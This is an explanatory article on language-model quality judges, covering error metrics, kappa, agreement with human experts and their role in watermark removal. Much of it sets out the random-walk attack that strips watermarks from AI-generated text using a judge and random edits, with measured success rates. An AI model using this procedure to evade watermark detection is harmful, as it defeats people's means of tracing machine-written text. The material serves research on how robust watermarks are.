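# Language models as judges of text quality: how reliably they detect degraded text

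## What a quality judge does and how its errors are counted

A quality judge is a language model, or a related scoring model, that rates a text or chooses between texts. Developers use judges to compare chatbots because there is too much output for people to read. Researchers who study watermarks, the hidden statistical signals that mark a text as machine-written, use judges more narrowly, to decide whether an altered text is still as good an answer as the original. People disagree about how well judges do this, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some definitions.

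One answer to the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" is "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The gluten traps the gas, so the dough swells." Changing "traps" to "releases" keeps the tone and grammar the same, but the answer no longer explains why dough rises.

Detecting the damage requires knowing that dough rises because gas stays inside it, recognizing that the new sentence contradicts this, and deciding that the error matters to someone who asked that question. The verdict should also stay the same after changes that don't matter, such as replacing "gives off" with "produces". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, treat these two requirements as separate properties. Invariance is how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that does not affect quality, and sensitivity is how often it changes after an edit that does.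 A judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, so a high invariance score means little on its own.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it damages the text, since rewriting a whole paragraph can be harmless and changing a couple of words can make a careful claim false. In one example from Chen, Chen and colleagues, an edit changes the claim that a method "may improve" performance to the claim that it "substantially and consistently improves" it.

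*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a quality function Q(x, y), the score between 0 and 1 that response y deserves as an answer to prompt x. The judge tries to estimate this score. An edited text is degraded if its Q is lower than the original's, and its quality is preserved if its Q is the same or higher. The edited text doesn't have to keep the original's meaning, so a different essay that would earn the same grade counts as quality preserved. The judge therefore has to assess the edited text as an answer to the prompt, not just compare it with the original.

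### What came before model judges

Nobody can look up Q, so researchers have always used substitutes. The oldest automatic ones, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarization, measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference answer. The damaged dough answer would score very well because it shares 20 of its 21 words with the original, while a good alternative ("Carbon dioxide from yeast digesting sugar gets caught in the stretchy gluten and puffs the dough up") would score badly because it shares only 9 of its 17. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this criticism, that such metrics depend on reference answers and capture only limited aspects of quality.

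Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it needs no reference text. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word). If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Fluent, predictable prose tends to have low perplexity, but repetitive prose can too, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

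Perplexity can also disagree with other measures of quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) reports the perplexity of unwatermarked texts by two models, along with scores from a reward model, which learns from human preferences to rate responses. Text from GPT-4o had a perplexity of 18.39 and a reward score of 1.85, while text from Llama 3.1 had a perplexity of 9.38 and a reward score of 0.27. Since lower perplexity and higher reward scores are better, Llama's text was much better by the first measure and worse by the second. These results don't settle which texts were better, but the two scores clearly measure different things.

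Human raters can catch the gluten error if they know about bread and are paying attention, but rating by hand takes a lot of time. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five models had written on 366 faulty student programs. That is tolerable for building a test set, but far too much for a procedure that edits a text hundreds of times and needs a judgment after every edit.

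### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the judge to score one text on its own. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a typical prompt for the judge to rate a response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to return only the number. To check an edit this way, one scores the original and the edited text separately and approves the edit if it scores at least as high. This can approve an edit that makes the text worse. With the dough answer, nothing draws the judge's attention to the gluten, so both versions might get 85 and the edit would be approved.

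In a comparison, the judge sees both texts together and says which is better. Judges can favour a text for its place in the prompt, so careful researchers ask twice, with the order swapped. When the judge is checking edits, it matters a lot whether it can declare a tie. One of the judges that Harel-Canada and colleagues tried had no tie option, and it passed an edit only if it preferred the edited text in both orders. If such a judge guesses at random when two texts are equally good, it will approve one harmless edit in four.

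Harmless edits are nearly always ties. In the set of 795 edited answers that Harel-Canada and colleagues built to test judges, human annotators found 354 cases of preserved quality, of which 341 were ties and 13 were improvements. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* allows a tie but warns that "ties are not allowed unless the responses are truly indistinguishable". That wording makes sense for picking the better of two chatbots, but for approving edits it discourages a verdict that is usually correct when the edit is harmless. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that model judges always returned a tie in the easiest case, where the two answers were identical.

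A judge can also use a list of criteria or a reference answer known to be good. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had 11 open models score single texts from 1 to 5, then checked whether the text with the higher score was the one people preferred. On average, the higher score went to the preferred text 73.6% of the time when the models had a reference answer and 67.8% of the time when they didn't.

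A judge assessing an edit can also be given a list of the changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues gave one judge the original, the edited text and a computed list of the differences, and asked whether the changes were acceptable. For the dough answer, this reduces the task to checking a single line, in which "traps" became "releases". The list may help less as edits accumulate. This kind of judge did worse than expected on long runs of edits, and the researchers suspected that the list had become too noisy to use.

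The form of the judge's answer also matters. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, found four judges steadier on tasks with a yes-or-no answer than on student essays graded from 1 to 6. The tests were small, with about ten samples per benchmark, and matching an exact grade on a six-point scale is harder than matching a yes-or-no answer. The judges' essay grades still correlated with the expected grades at 0.90 or above.

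All of these requests suit a prompted language model, which reads its instructions each time and can explain its verdict. A reward model instead takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, usually with no explanation. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that a reward model's training data determine its criteria, so a user can't instruct it to judge factual errors in one case and tone in another. It also has no built-in standard for when two texts are equally good, so using it to judge edits requires someone to choose how far the score may move before a text counts as degraded. Harel-Canada and colleagues set this threshold at 0.46 for the reward model they relied on most. Loosening the threshold passes more damaged texts but blocks fewer good ones.

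### Counting the errors

A judge of edits can go wrong in two ways. A false approval passes a degraded text. A false rejection blocks a text whose quality was preserved. Here are invented counts for a judge that looked at 200 edited texts which people had already labelled:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality preserved | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Degraded | 16 | 4 | 20 |
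| Total | 187 | 13 | 200 |

The judge is meant to catch degraded texts, but it approved 16 of the 20, a false approval rate of 80%. Its results on three other measures look respectable despite this failure. It agrees with the human labels on 171 + 4 = 175 of the 200 texts, or 87.5%. Its recall, the share of preserved texts that it approves, is 171 out of 180, or 95%. Its approval precision, the share of approved texts whose quality was preserved, is 171 out of 187, or 91.4%.

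Cohen's kappa is a standard way to expose this. It is agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human raters called 90% of the texts preserved, and the judge approved 93.5%. If both had judged at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on approval 0.9 × 0.935 = 84.15% of the time and on rejection 0.1 × 0.065 = 0.65% of the time, for a chance agreement of 84.8%. Their observed agreement was 87.5%, so kappa is (0.875 − 0.848) / (1 − 0.848), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

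The table below compares this judge with two other cases. In the middle column, the same judge, with the same two error rates, judges a set in which half the texts are degraded. In the last column, a judge approves every text without reading it.

| | Judge, 10% degraded | Same judge, 50% degraded | Approves everything, 10% degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 87.5% | 57.5% | 90% |
| Approval precision | 91.4% | 54.3% | 90% |
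| Recall | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| False approval rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 |

The judge that reads nothing has the highest raw agreement of the three. Approval precision depends heavily on the proportion of bad texts, so a precision figure means little without that proportion. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' set, where people called 441 of the 795 edits degraded, approving everything would give a precision of about 45%.

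Real models can behave like the invented judge. Most of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested approved more than 96% of the valid feedback on student programs but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These misses had little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

When chance agreement is high, kappa can be low even though observed agreement is high, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged from the left eye whether each of 60 dogs was fit to breed, and they agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Nearly all the verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then rebalanced the table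 so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, kept the same 53 agreements, and got a kappa of 0.77. The original low kappa was a reasonable warning, since the examiners had agreed on a "no" only once. But because kappa depends on the mix of verdicts, kappas from test sets with different mixes are not directly comparable.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. A judge with 85% agreement there has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that the human rater called a tie, which judges are likely to find harder.

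When a judge is used to estimate the share of good texts in a batch, rather than to filter the batch, its two kinds of error can offset each other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If a share θ of the responses is actually good, the judge will approve 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) of them. At θ = 0.75, the approved share equals the true share. If only half the responses are good, the judge approves 60%, and if 90% are good, it approves 84%. The judge therefore overrates systems whose true share is below 75% and underrates those above it, which shrinks the measured difference between good and bad systems.

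### Why watermarking needs a judge

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random, favouring high scores. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use a random number generator to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each draw, then add a small bonus to the score of every green token. The preceding text sets the generator's starting point, so the lists change at each step, but anyone who knows the procedure can rebuild them. The version in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) also uses a secret key, so only someone with the key can rebuild the lists. The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green token when many words would fit, but has almost no effect when only one would, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

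The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens without using the language model, then measures how far the count exceeds what ordinary text would contain. If green lists hold a fraction γ of the vocabulary and the text has T tokens, ordinary text should have about γT green tokens, and the z-score is (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)). In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' example, a 36-token text with γ = 0.25 should contain 9 green tokens but contains 28. The z-score is a little over 7 (they report 7.4), which ordinary text would reach by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion. They suggest a threshold of 4, which ordinary text would cross about 3 times in 100,000.

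The watermark can damage the text because the bonus sometimes selects a word that the model would not otherwise have chosen. A bigger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but does more damage. Predictable text suffers most because almost any substitution makes it worse. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes some later schemes that leave the model's word probabilities unchanged under stated conditions. For the other schemes, someone has to measure the damage, and a judge is the obvious tool.

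Removing a watermark only matters if the text keeps its quality, since replacing the text with gibberish would remove any watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that clearing a watermark from a long text means changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more, and any of those changes could reverse the meaning, as replacing "traps" with "releases" would. Zhang and colleagues define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without significantly degrading the text. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. In the proof, the attacker has a quality oracle, a judge that approves or rejects each candidate text and never makes a mistake.

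## The case that a capable model can check quality

A judge that never makes a mistake is an idealization, but Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that their assumptions typically hold in practice. Earlier that year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* had provided some evidence for trusting model judges by showing that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

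### Agreement with human experts

The MT-Bench researchers wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, coding and mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged answers to the same questions. Each figure below is the chance that two raters gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

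| | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First answers, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up answers, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up answers, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The 85% figure excludes ties, which removes many difficult cases. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its verdict flipped. The excluded pairs therefore include those on which GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts, as well as those on which a rater saw no difference. For first answers, only 859 of the 1,343 votes remained. A judge of edits can't skip these cases, because a tie is usually the right verdict on a harmless edit. The results that include ties are more relevant to judging edits, and GPT-4 still did about as well on them as a second expert would have.

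A judge can match a second expert and still make errors, since the experts disagreed with each other on about one pair in five even without ties. If each expert independently picks the better answer 90% of the time, two experts will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, close to the observed figure. A judge that was always right would agree with an expert 90% of the time. On these assumptions, GPT-4's 85% agreement would mean that it picked the better answer about 94% of the time, more often than the experts did.

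That estimate probably overrates GPT-4, because it assumes that GPT-4 and the experts make unrelated mistakes. If confident prose tends to mislead both, they will agree more often without being right more often. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority vote 85% of the time on first answers, while individual experts matched it 90% of the time. This second comparison favors the experts, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-4 is roughly on par with a single expert. The choice of baseline is still unsettled. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tests judges on tasks such as summarizing computer code, reports a matched human baseline alongside the usual figure for agreement between humans.

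Excluding ties, agreement rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. An original and a lightly edited copy are usually closer in quality than two chatbots' answers, so the lower end of that range is probably the better guide to how GPT-4 would have done on edits.

Some of the disagreements may have been the experts' mistakes. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. But they saw an argument for only one side, and a fluent argument can persuade people even when it is wrong.

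Several studies from 2026 also found that newer judges agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a judge decided whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. It agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compared judges with five experts on three scores. Kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 between the judge and an expert, and from 0.62 to 0.91 between two experts. In *The Alien Space of Science*, GPT-5.5 compared research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That test used just ten pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge ran from 54% to 80%, so it can't show that the judge was better than an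 expert.

Model judges do not always match human experts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and model judges made the same head-to-head comparisons of answers to clinicians' questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.067 for a panel of models. The judges also reported more lopsided wins than the specialists did. As with MT-Bench, the judges did best where the difference in quality was probably largest.

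### Why recognizing quality might be enough

Zhang and colleagues needed a judge to check whether a text is still as good after an attacker removes its watermark. An attacker whose own model adds no watermark and is as capable as the one that wrote the text could use that model instead. Their theorem is therefore about a weaker attacker, who can't produce text of this quality but may be able to recognize it.

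Zhang and colleagues required equal quality but not equal meaning because a watermark could be part of the meaning. When a model writes a story, for example, the watermark could be in the choice of characters' names, and no rewording that kept the names would remove it. If the prompt had specified the names, the model could not have hidden a watermark in them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can judge quality because "verification is easier than generation". A model that can write a good essay should be able to tell whether an essay is good. Their theorem requires only the weaker claim that checking is no harder than writing. The judge also has to discern quality only up to the level of the watermarked model's own output, so it needn't distinguish a very good essay from a brilliant one. They posit the general principle "without formal proof", and experiments are needed to test whether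 it holds for text.

If the principle is right, an attacker always has a suitable judge, because they can ask the watermarked model itself to grade the text. The watermark should not interfere with the grading. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) points out that a watermark needs many acceptable ways to word an output, and a yes-or-no verdict or a single number leaves almost no room for one.

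### How the theorem works

The proof combines the judge with a source of small random changes, which Zhang and colleagues call a perturbation oracle. The judge first scores the watermarked text. The oracle then makes a random change, and the judge scores the result. The procedure keeps the change if the new score is at least as high as the original's, and otherwise discards it and tries another. In the dough answer from earlier, replacing "gives off" with "produces" would pass, but replacing "traps" with "releases" would fail. The oracle makes each later change to the most recently accepted text, but the procedure always compares the new score with the original's.

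This is a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, its position no longer depends on where it started, just as a well-shuffled deck no longer reflects its original order. The chance of ending at a particular text depends on which changes are possible and which texts are good enough. The watermark's key affects neither, so the final text is effectively independent of the key.

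Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good answers and each key marks a random ten of them as watermarked. The walk starts at one of those ten. Once its position no longer depends on where it started, it has a 1% chance of being on a marked answer, the same chance as for an answer that someone wrote without knowing the key. This is the detector's false positive rate, which a useful detector has to keep low to avoid accusing innocent people.

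The argument requires that the random changes preserve quality with at least some minimum probability, though it can be well below one. If only half the changes preserve quality, the walk needs roughly twice as many attempts. The walk must also be able to reach any good answer from any other through a series of good answers, without getting stuck in a fixed cycle. This fails if a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to an equation in a required format, but then there is also no choice of wording in which to embed a watermark.

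Under these conditions, the basic theorem gives a success probability of about

(1 − ε) / 2

where ε is the detector's false positive rate. If ε is 10%, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. Success means that the detector no longer flags the text and that its quality is at least as high as the original's. The division by two is there because the basic version assumes a well-connected set of answers only when the original is of at least median quality. A fuller version excludes only the worst v% of originals, and for a long enough walk the probability approaches (1 − v/100)(1 − ε). With v = 5 and ε = 1%, that is about 94%.

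The theorem expresses the number of steps in terms of the walk's mixing time, which is how long the walk takes to reach a point where its position barely depends on where it started. Nobody can calculate the mixing time for the set of all good essays, so the theorem doesn't give a number of steps for real text.

### Where the proof needs an exact judge

The proof uses the judge to keep the walk inside the set of good answers. Every accepted text scores at least as high as the original, so the final text does too. A single false approval breaks this guarantee. If the judge accepts "releases", the walk leaves the set, and later changes build on a wrong answer.

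False approvals do less harm to the theorem's other claim, that the attack removes the watermark. A judge that consistently missed certain flaws would accept a larger set of texts, some of them bad. As long as that set was still well connected and the judge's errors were unrelated to the key, the walk would still reach a text that didn't depend on where it started. The attacker would end up with a text that had no detectable watermark but might not be any good. False rejections, by contrast, slow the walk down, and enough of them could make some good answers unreachable from others.

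Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real judge "may not be perfect". They suggest relaxing the definition of success to allow a small loss of quality, γ, so that the final text y′ only has to satisfy

Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) − γ

where y is the original. They don't develop this version, and for simplicity they prove the theorem for an exact judge and no loss.

The relaxed definition would help with a judge whose errors are always small. If its scores were always within 0.02 of the true quality, an approved text could be at most 0.04 worse than the original. The loss wouldn't grow with the length of the walk, because the judge compares every candidate with the original. One would still have to assume that the set of texts this judge approves is well connected.

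A small γ does not cover a judge that is usually right but occasionally misses a serious error. Such a judge could score 99 texts perfectly and then give the "releases" answer the same score as the original, and a long walk gives it many chances to make that mistake. How far the theorem applies in practice therefore depends on how large a judge's worst errors are, as well as how often it errs.

### What GPT-4 made of the edited texts

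Zhang and colleagues also tested the procedure on text with three watermarks: Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list scheme; Unigram, a variant designed to withstand a limited number of edits; and EXP, which preserves the model's word probabilities when averaged over possible keys. Judges weaker than GPT-4 did the filtering, and GPT-4 then compared the final texts with the originals, so the procedure couldn't succeed just by exploiting quirks of the final judge.

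GPT-4 compared the edited text with the original and chose one of five verdicts, from one text being much better to the other being much better. A strong preference for the edited text scored +1, a strong preference for the original scored −1, and any other verdict scored 0. The average score was −0.0877 for the green-list watermark, −0.0812 for Unigram and −0.0675 for EXP, which Zhang and colleagues describe as minor degradation.

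The averages do rule out some bad outcomes. If GPT-4 had strongly preferred most of the originals, they would have been much closer to −1, unless it had also strongly preferred many of the edited texts. But slight losses don't register at all on this scale. Here are two invented sets of 1,000 verdicts that would both give an average of −0.088:

| | Mostly equal | Mostly slightly worse |
|---|---|---|
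| Original much better | 88 | 88 |
| Original slightly better | 0 | 912 |
| Similar quality | 912 | 0 |
| Edited text better | 0 | 0 |
| Average on the scale used | −0.088 | −0.088 |
| Average if slight preferences count as half | −0.088 | −0.544 |

In the second set, GPT-4 judges the original better every time. The real verdicts probably fell between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues plotted the full range of verdicts for about 200 texts with the green-list watermark, and judged the damage there to be typically minor too. But an average that ignores slight losses can't test the theorem's guarantee of no loss in quality.

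Strong preferences can also cancel out. If GPT-4 strongly favours whichever text comes first, it gives +1 in one order and −1 in the other, which averages to zero. Zhang and colleagues knew that GPT-4 leaned towards the first text and used both orders to correct for it. This removes the bias from the average, but a judge that strongly favours the first text then gets the same average score as one that rates the two texts as equal.

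One of their examples shows that a score of zero can hide a factual error. In the original, a machine-written sports story, a football player travels to Indianapolis "from the middle of Iowa on a bus". After ten accepted changes, he "drove from Iowa City, Iowa, straight down the I-35 corridor" to get there. Interstate 35 doesn't go through either city, but GPT-4 gave this version a score of 0. The story was already fictional, and many readers wouldn't notice the mistake, but an editor who knew the roads would have marked it down.

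The averages also include only the texts from which the procedure removed the watermark. That is reasonable for measuring how much removal reduces quality, but it doesn't give the share of all attempts that removed the watermark and kept the quality intact, which is the probability in the theorem.

To check that GPT-4 could recognize bad text, Zhang and colleagues had the weak model that supplied the random changes write 40 texts by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text in all 40 cases, whichever text came first. This is good evidence that GPT-4 notices severe damage. With no misses in 40, its true miss rate on texts this bad is probably below about 7%. The test provides little evidence about subtler damage, because a text written entirely by a weak model is far worse than a good text with one wrong verb.

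Zhang and colleagues also concluded from the control that the judge was crucial to keeping quality high. That may well be true, but the control both removed the judge and had the weak model write everything from scratch instead of making small changes to a good text. A control that made the same small changes and accepted all of them would have isolated the judge's contribution.

### Why judges might improve

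Zhang and colleagues expect quality to become easier to assess as models become more capable and handle more kinds of media. Edelman and colleagues add that this favours the attacker, because stronger models provide better judges and better sources of changes but don't make watermarks easier to embed. On this view, the flaws in a 2023 judge are temporary.

Comparisons with human raters are a poor way to check this prediction. GPT-4 was already roughly level with the experts on MT-Bench, and the newer judges are roughly level with people on other tasks. Once a judge is that good, disagreement among the human raters limits its agreement score, so the judge could improve a great deal while the score barely rises. Showing the improvement would require texts whose faults are known in advance.

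Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their main judge could miss simple errors, such as wrong capital letters and irrelevant phrases, so they had a second model check what it approved. Edelman and colleagues wrote that the implementation "does not work perfectly", and Barak said in a 2023 talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, that the change in quality "is not zero". They presented the experiments as a proof of concept, and Harel-Canada and colleagues later tested the assumptions behind them more stringently.

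## The case that model judges miss degraded text

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested judges on the task the theorem requires of them, deciding whether an edited text is still as good as the original. The best judge they tried was wrong about more than one text in five. They then had a cheaper judge filter long runs of edits, and people who read a sample of the finished texts found about 60% worse than the originals. The researchers concluded that removing a watermark without spoiling the text is much harder than the theorem suggests.

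### The Sandcastles benchmark

To build their test set, Sandcastles, the researchers took 100 prompts from a public collection of questions people had asked chatbots, generated watermarked answers, and edited each answer up to 20 times, with each edit building on the last. After the 1st, 10th and 20th edits, a human rater compared the edited text with the original without knowing which was which, and could pick either one or call a tie.

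A text counted as degraded if the original was preferred to it, and as quality preserved otherwise. This produced 795 labelled comparisons. The researchers trained judges on 556 of them and held back the other 239 for testing, of which 104 were preserved and 135 degraded. Only one of the 104 preserved texts improved on its original, and the rest were ties.

Counting ties as preserved follows the theorem's definition, but a tie can also mean that the rater didn't notice a difference. If a rater had skimmed the dough answer and missed the change from "traps" to "releases", the benchmark would have listed the damaged text as preserved, and a judge that caught the error would have lost a point.

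### The judges and their scores

Harel-Canada and colleagues started with the suggestion that an attacker could use the watermarked model itself as the judge. They wrote eight prompts for Llama 3.1 70B, which they also used to generate watermarked text. Some prompts had the model give grades, and others had it pick the better text. The simplest was a yes-or-no question about whether the second text was at least as good as the first.

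Two of the designs did better than the rest. MutationOracle uses the yes-or-no question, but its prompt also states that one text is an edited version of the other. It runs the question twice, with the order swapped, and approves the edit only if both answers are yes. DiffOracle, described earlier, receives a computed list of the changes. The researchers also fine-tuned both designs, training the underlying model further on the 556 training comparisons.

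For comparison, they tried six reward models, along with Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading text. They also gave the grading task to GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. These are some of the results on the 239 test texts:

| Judge | Approval precision | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MutationOracle, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| DiffOracle, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| DiffOracle, fine-tuned Llama | 69.1% | 76.9% |
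| MutationOracle, fine-tuned Llama | 81.2% | 71.8% |
| DiffOracle, Llama | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| InternLM reward model | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo as a grader | 76.2% | 67.6% |
| MutationOracle, Llama | 84.6% | 66.9% |
| Llama, grading each text separately | 49.5% | 39.9% |
| Llama, must prefer the edited text in both orders | 50.0% | 37.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 43.5% | 26.4% |

The wording of the request made a large difference. The same Llama model scored 37.1% when it had to prefer the edited text and 70.9% when it had a list of changes to assess. Using a more expensive model didn't help much by itself, since GPT-4-Turbo as a grader scored lower than Llama with the list. The top three judges' scores are too close to rank, because with 239 texts the margin of error on a score near 77% is about five percentage points either way.

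Fine-tuning raised the F1 of both Llama designs by about five or six points. The judges may have become better at detecting damage, or they may have learned where these raters set the boundary between a tie and a slight loss. We can't tell which from this benchmark, because the training and test labels came from the same exercise.

### What an F1 of 77.4% means

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

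F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Approval precision and recall give an F1 for the preserved texts. Treating the degraded texts as the ones to find gives a second F1. The overall F1 appears to be the average of the two, weighted by the number of texts in each class. The paper doesn't say so, but this formula reproduces the published scores of all six reward models and both fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and one can use it to recover the counts behind those scores.

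The best judge approved 76 of the 104 preserved texts and 26 of the 135 degraded ones. Its F1 was 73.8% on the preserved class and 80.1% on the degraded class, so the overall figure is

(104 × 73.8% + 135 × 80.1%) / 239 = 77.4%

A judge that approves every text has a precision of 104/239 (43.5%) and a recall of 100% for the preserved class, so its F1 for that class is 60.6%. It never identifies a degraded text, so its F1 for the degraded class is zero and its weighted average F1 is 26.4%. A judge that rejects every text has an F1 of zero for the preserved class and 72.2% for the degraded class, for a weighted average of 40.8%. Tossing a coin gives a weighted average of about 50%.

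Against these baselines, 77.4% is a real but limited achievement, corresponding to a kappa of about 0.54, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Three of the eight Llama prompts did worse than chance.

The paper's abstract reports 77% accuracy, but the figure is an F1 score. The mistake makes little difference for the best judge, which was right on 185 of 239 texts, also 77.4%. It would matter for other entries in the table, such as a judge that approves everything, which has an accuracy of 43.5% and an F1 of 26.4%. The paper also says the best judge was wrong nearly one time in five, but 54 mistakes in 239 texts is closer to one in four.

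The Skywork reward model's scores exactly match those of a judge that approves everything. The model had scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a leaderboard that tests whether reward models give the better of two responses the higher score. Harel-Canada and colleagues take this as a sign that general training on human preferences doesn't suit checking edits.

A simpler explanation is that the threshold was wrong. If the threshold allows too large a drop in a reward model's score, every edit passes, however well the model ranks texts. INFORM, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score in the study (95.1), had the opposite problem and approved only 32 of the 239 texts. Both results are reasons to adjust a reward model before using it as a filter, but they aren't good evidence that the model's scores failed to reflect the damage.

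### Which number matters for a filter

F1 gives similar weight to false approvals and false rejections, but a false approval usually does far more harm when someone is filtering edits. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Judge | Degraded texts approved (of 135) | Preserved texts rejected (of 104) | Approval precision | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MutationOracle, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 26 | 28 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
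| InternLM reward model | 35 | 37 | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| INFORM reward model | 11 | 83 | 65.6% | 54.4% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 104 | none approved | 40.8% |
| Skywork reward model | 135 | 0 | 43.5% | 26.4% |

INFORM approved far fewer degraded texts than InternLM did, but also far fewer good ones. About a third of the texts each judge approved were degraded, so someone who needed a given number of approved texts would get about as many bad ones from either judge, but would wait longer with INFORM. For this purpose, approval precision is a better guide than F1 or the false approval rate alone.

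The untuned MutationOracle had the highest approval precision in the study, at 84.6%, ten points above that of the judge with the highest F1. About 15% of the texts it approved were degraded. Its own F1 was only 66.9%, because it rejected many good edits. These two published scores don't correspond exactly to any whole-number counts on the test set, so its error rates are uncertain. The nearest possible counts imply that it approved between 30% and 45% of the preserved texts and about 5% of the degraded ones. A patient attacker might well prefer this judge despite its many rejections, because its approvals were the most reliable.

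MutationOracle, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, was too expensive to run after every edit in a long series, so Harel-Canada and colleagues compared two judges they could run themselves, the fine-tuned DiffOracle and the InternLM reward model. DiffOracle had the higher F1 on the benchmark, 76.9% to 69.8%. But when each judge filtered a run of 150 edits, people found that quality was preserved in 47.8% of the final texts with InternLM and 40.0% with DiffOracle. The researchers estimated an 85% probability that InternLM was the better judge and used it for the rest of the study.

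The reversal is only suggestive, since an 85% probability leaves a fair chance that the benchmark's order was right. The main experiment used a judge that had approved 26% of the degraded texts on the benchmark, compared with 19% for the best judge and perhaps 5% for the untuned MutationOracle. The experiment therefore can't show how well a more careful filter would have done.

### What people made of the finished texts

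For the main experiment, the researchers generated new watermarked essays, news articles and stories. They tested three watermarks against seven kinds of edit, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document, for a total of 21 conditions. InternLM checked every edit. The researchers counted a watermark as removed if the detector's score fell to a level normal for unwatermarked text. The procedure removed the watermark 26.1% of the time, averaged over the 21 conditions.

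Ten volunteers then compared finished texts with their originals, again without knowing which was which. They reviewed only texts that had lost their watermark, up to 20 per condition and 289 in total. They judged 172 of these (59.5%) to be worse than the original and 117 to be at least as good. When the researchers multiplied the removal rate in each condition by the share of texts judged at least as good, the average success rate fell from 26.1% to 10.5%.

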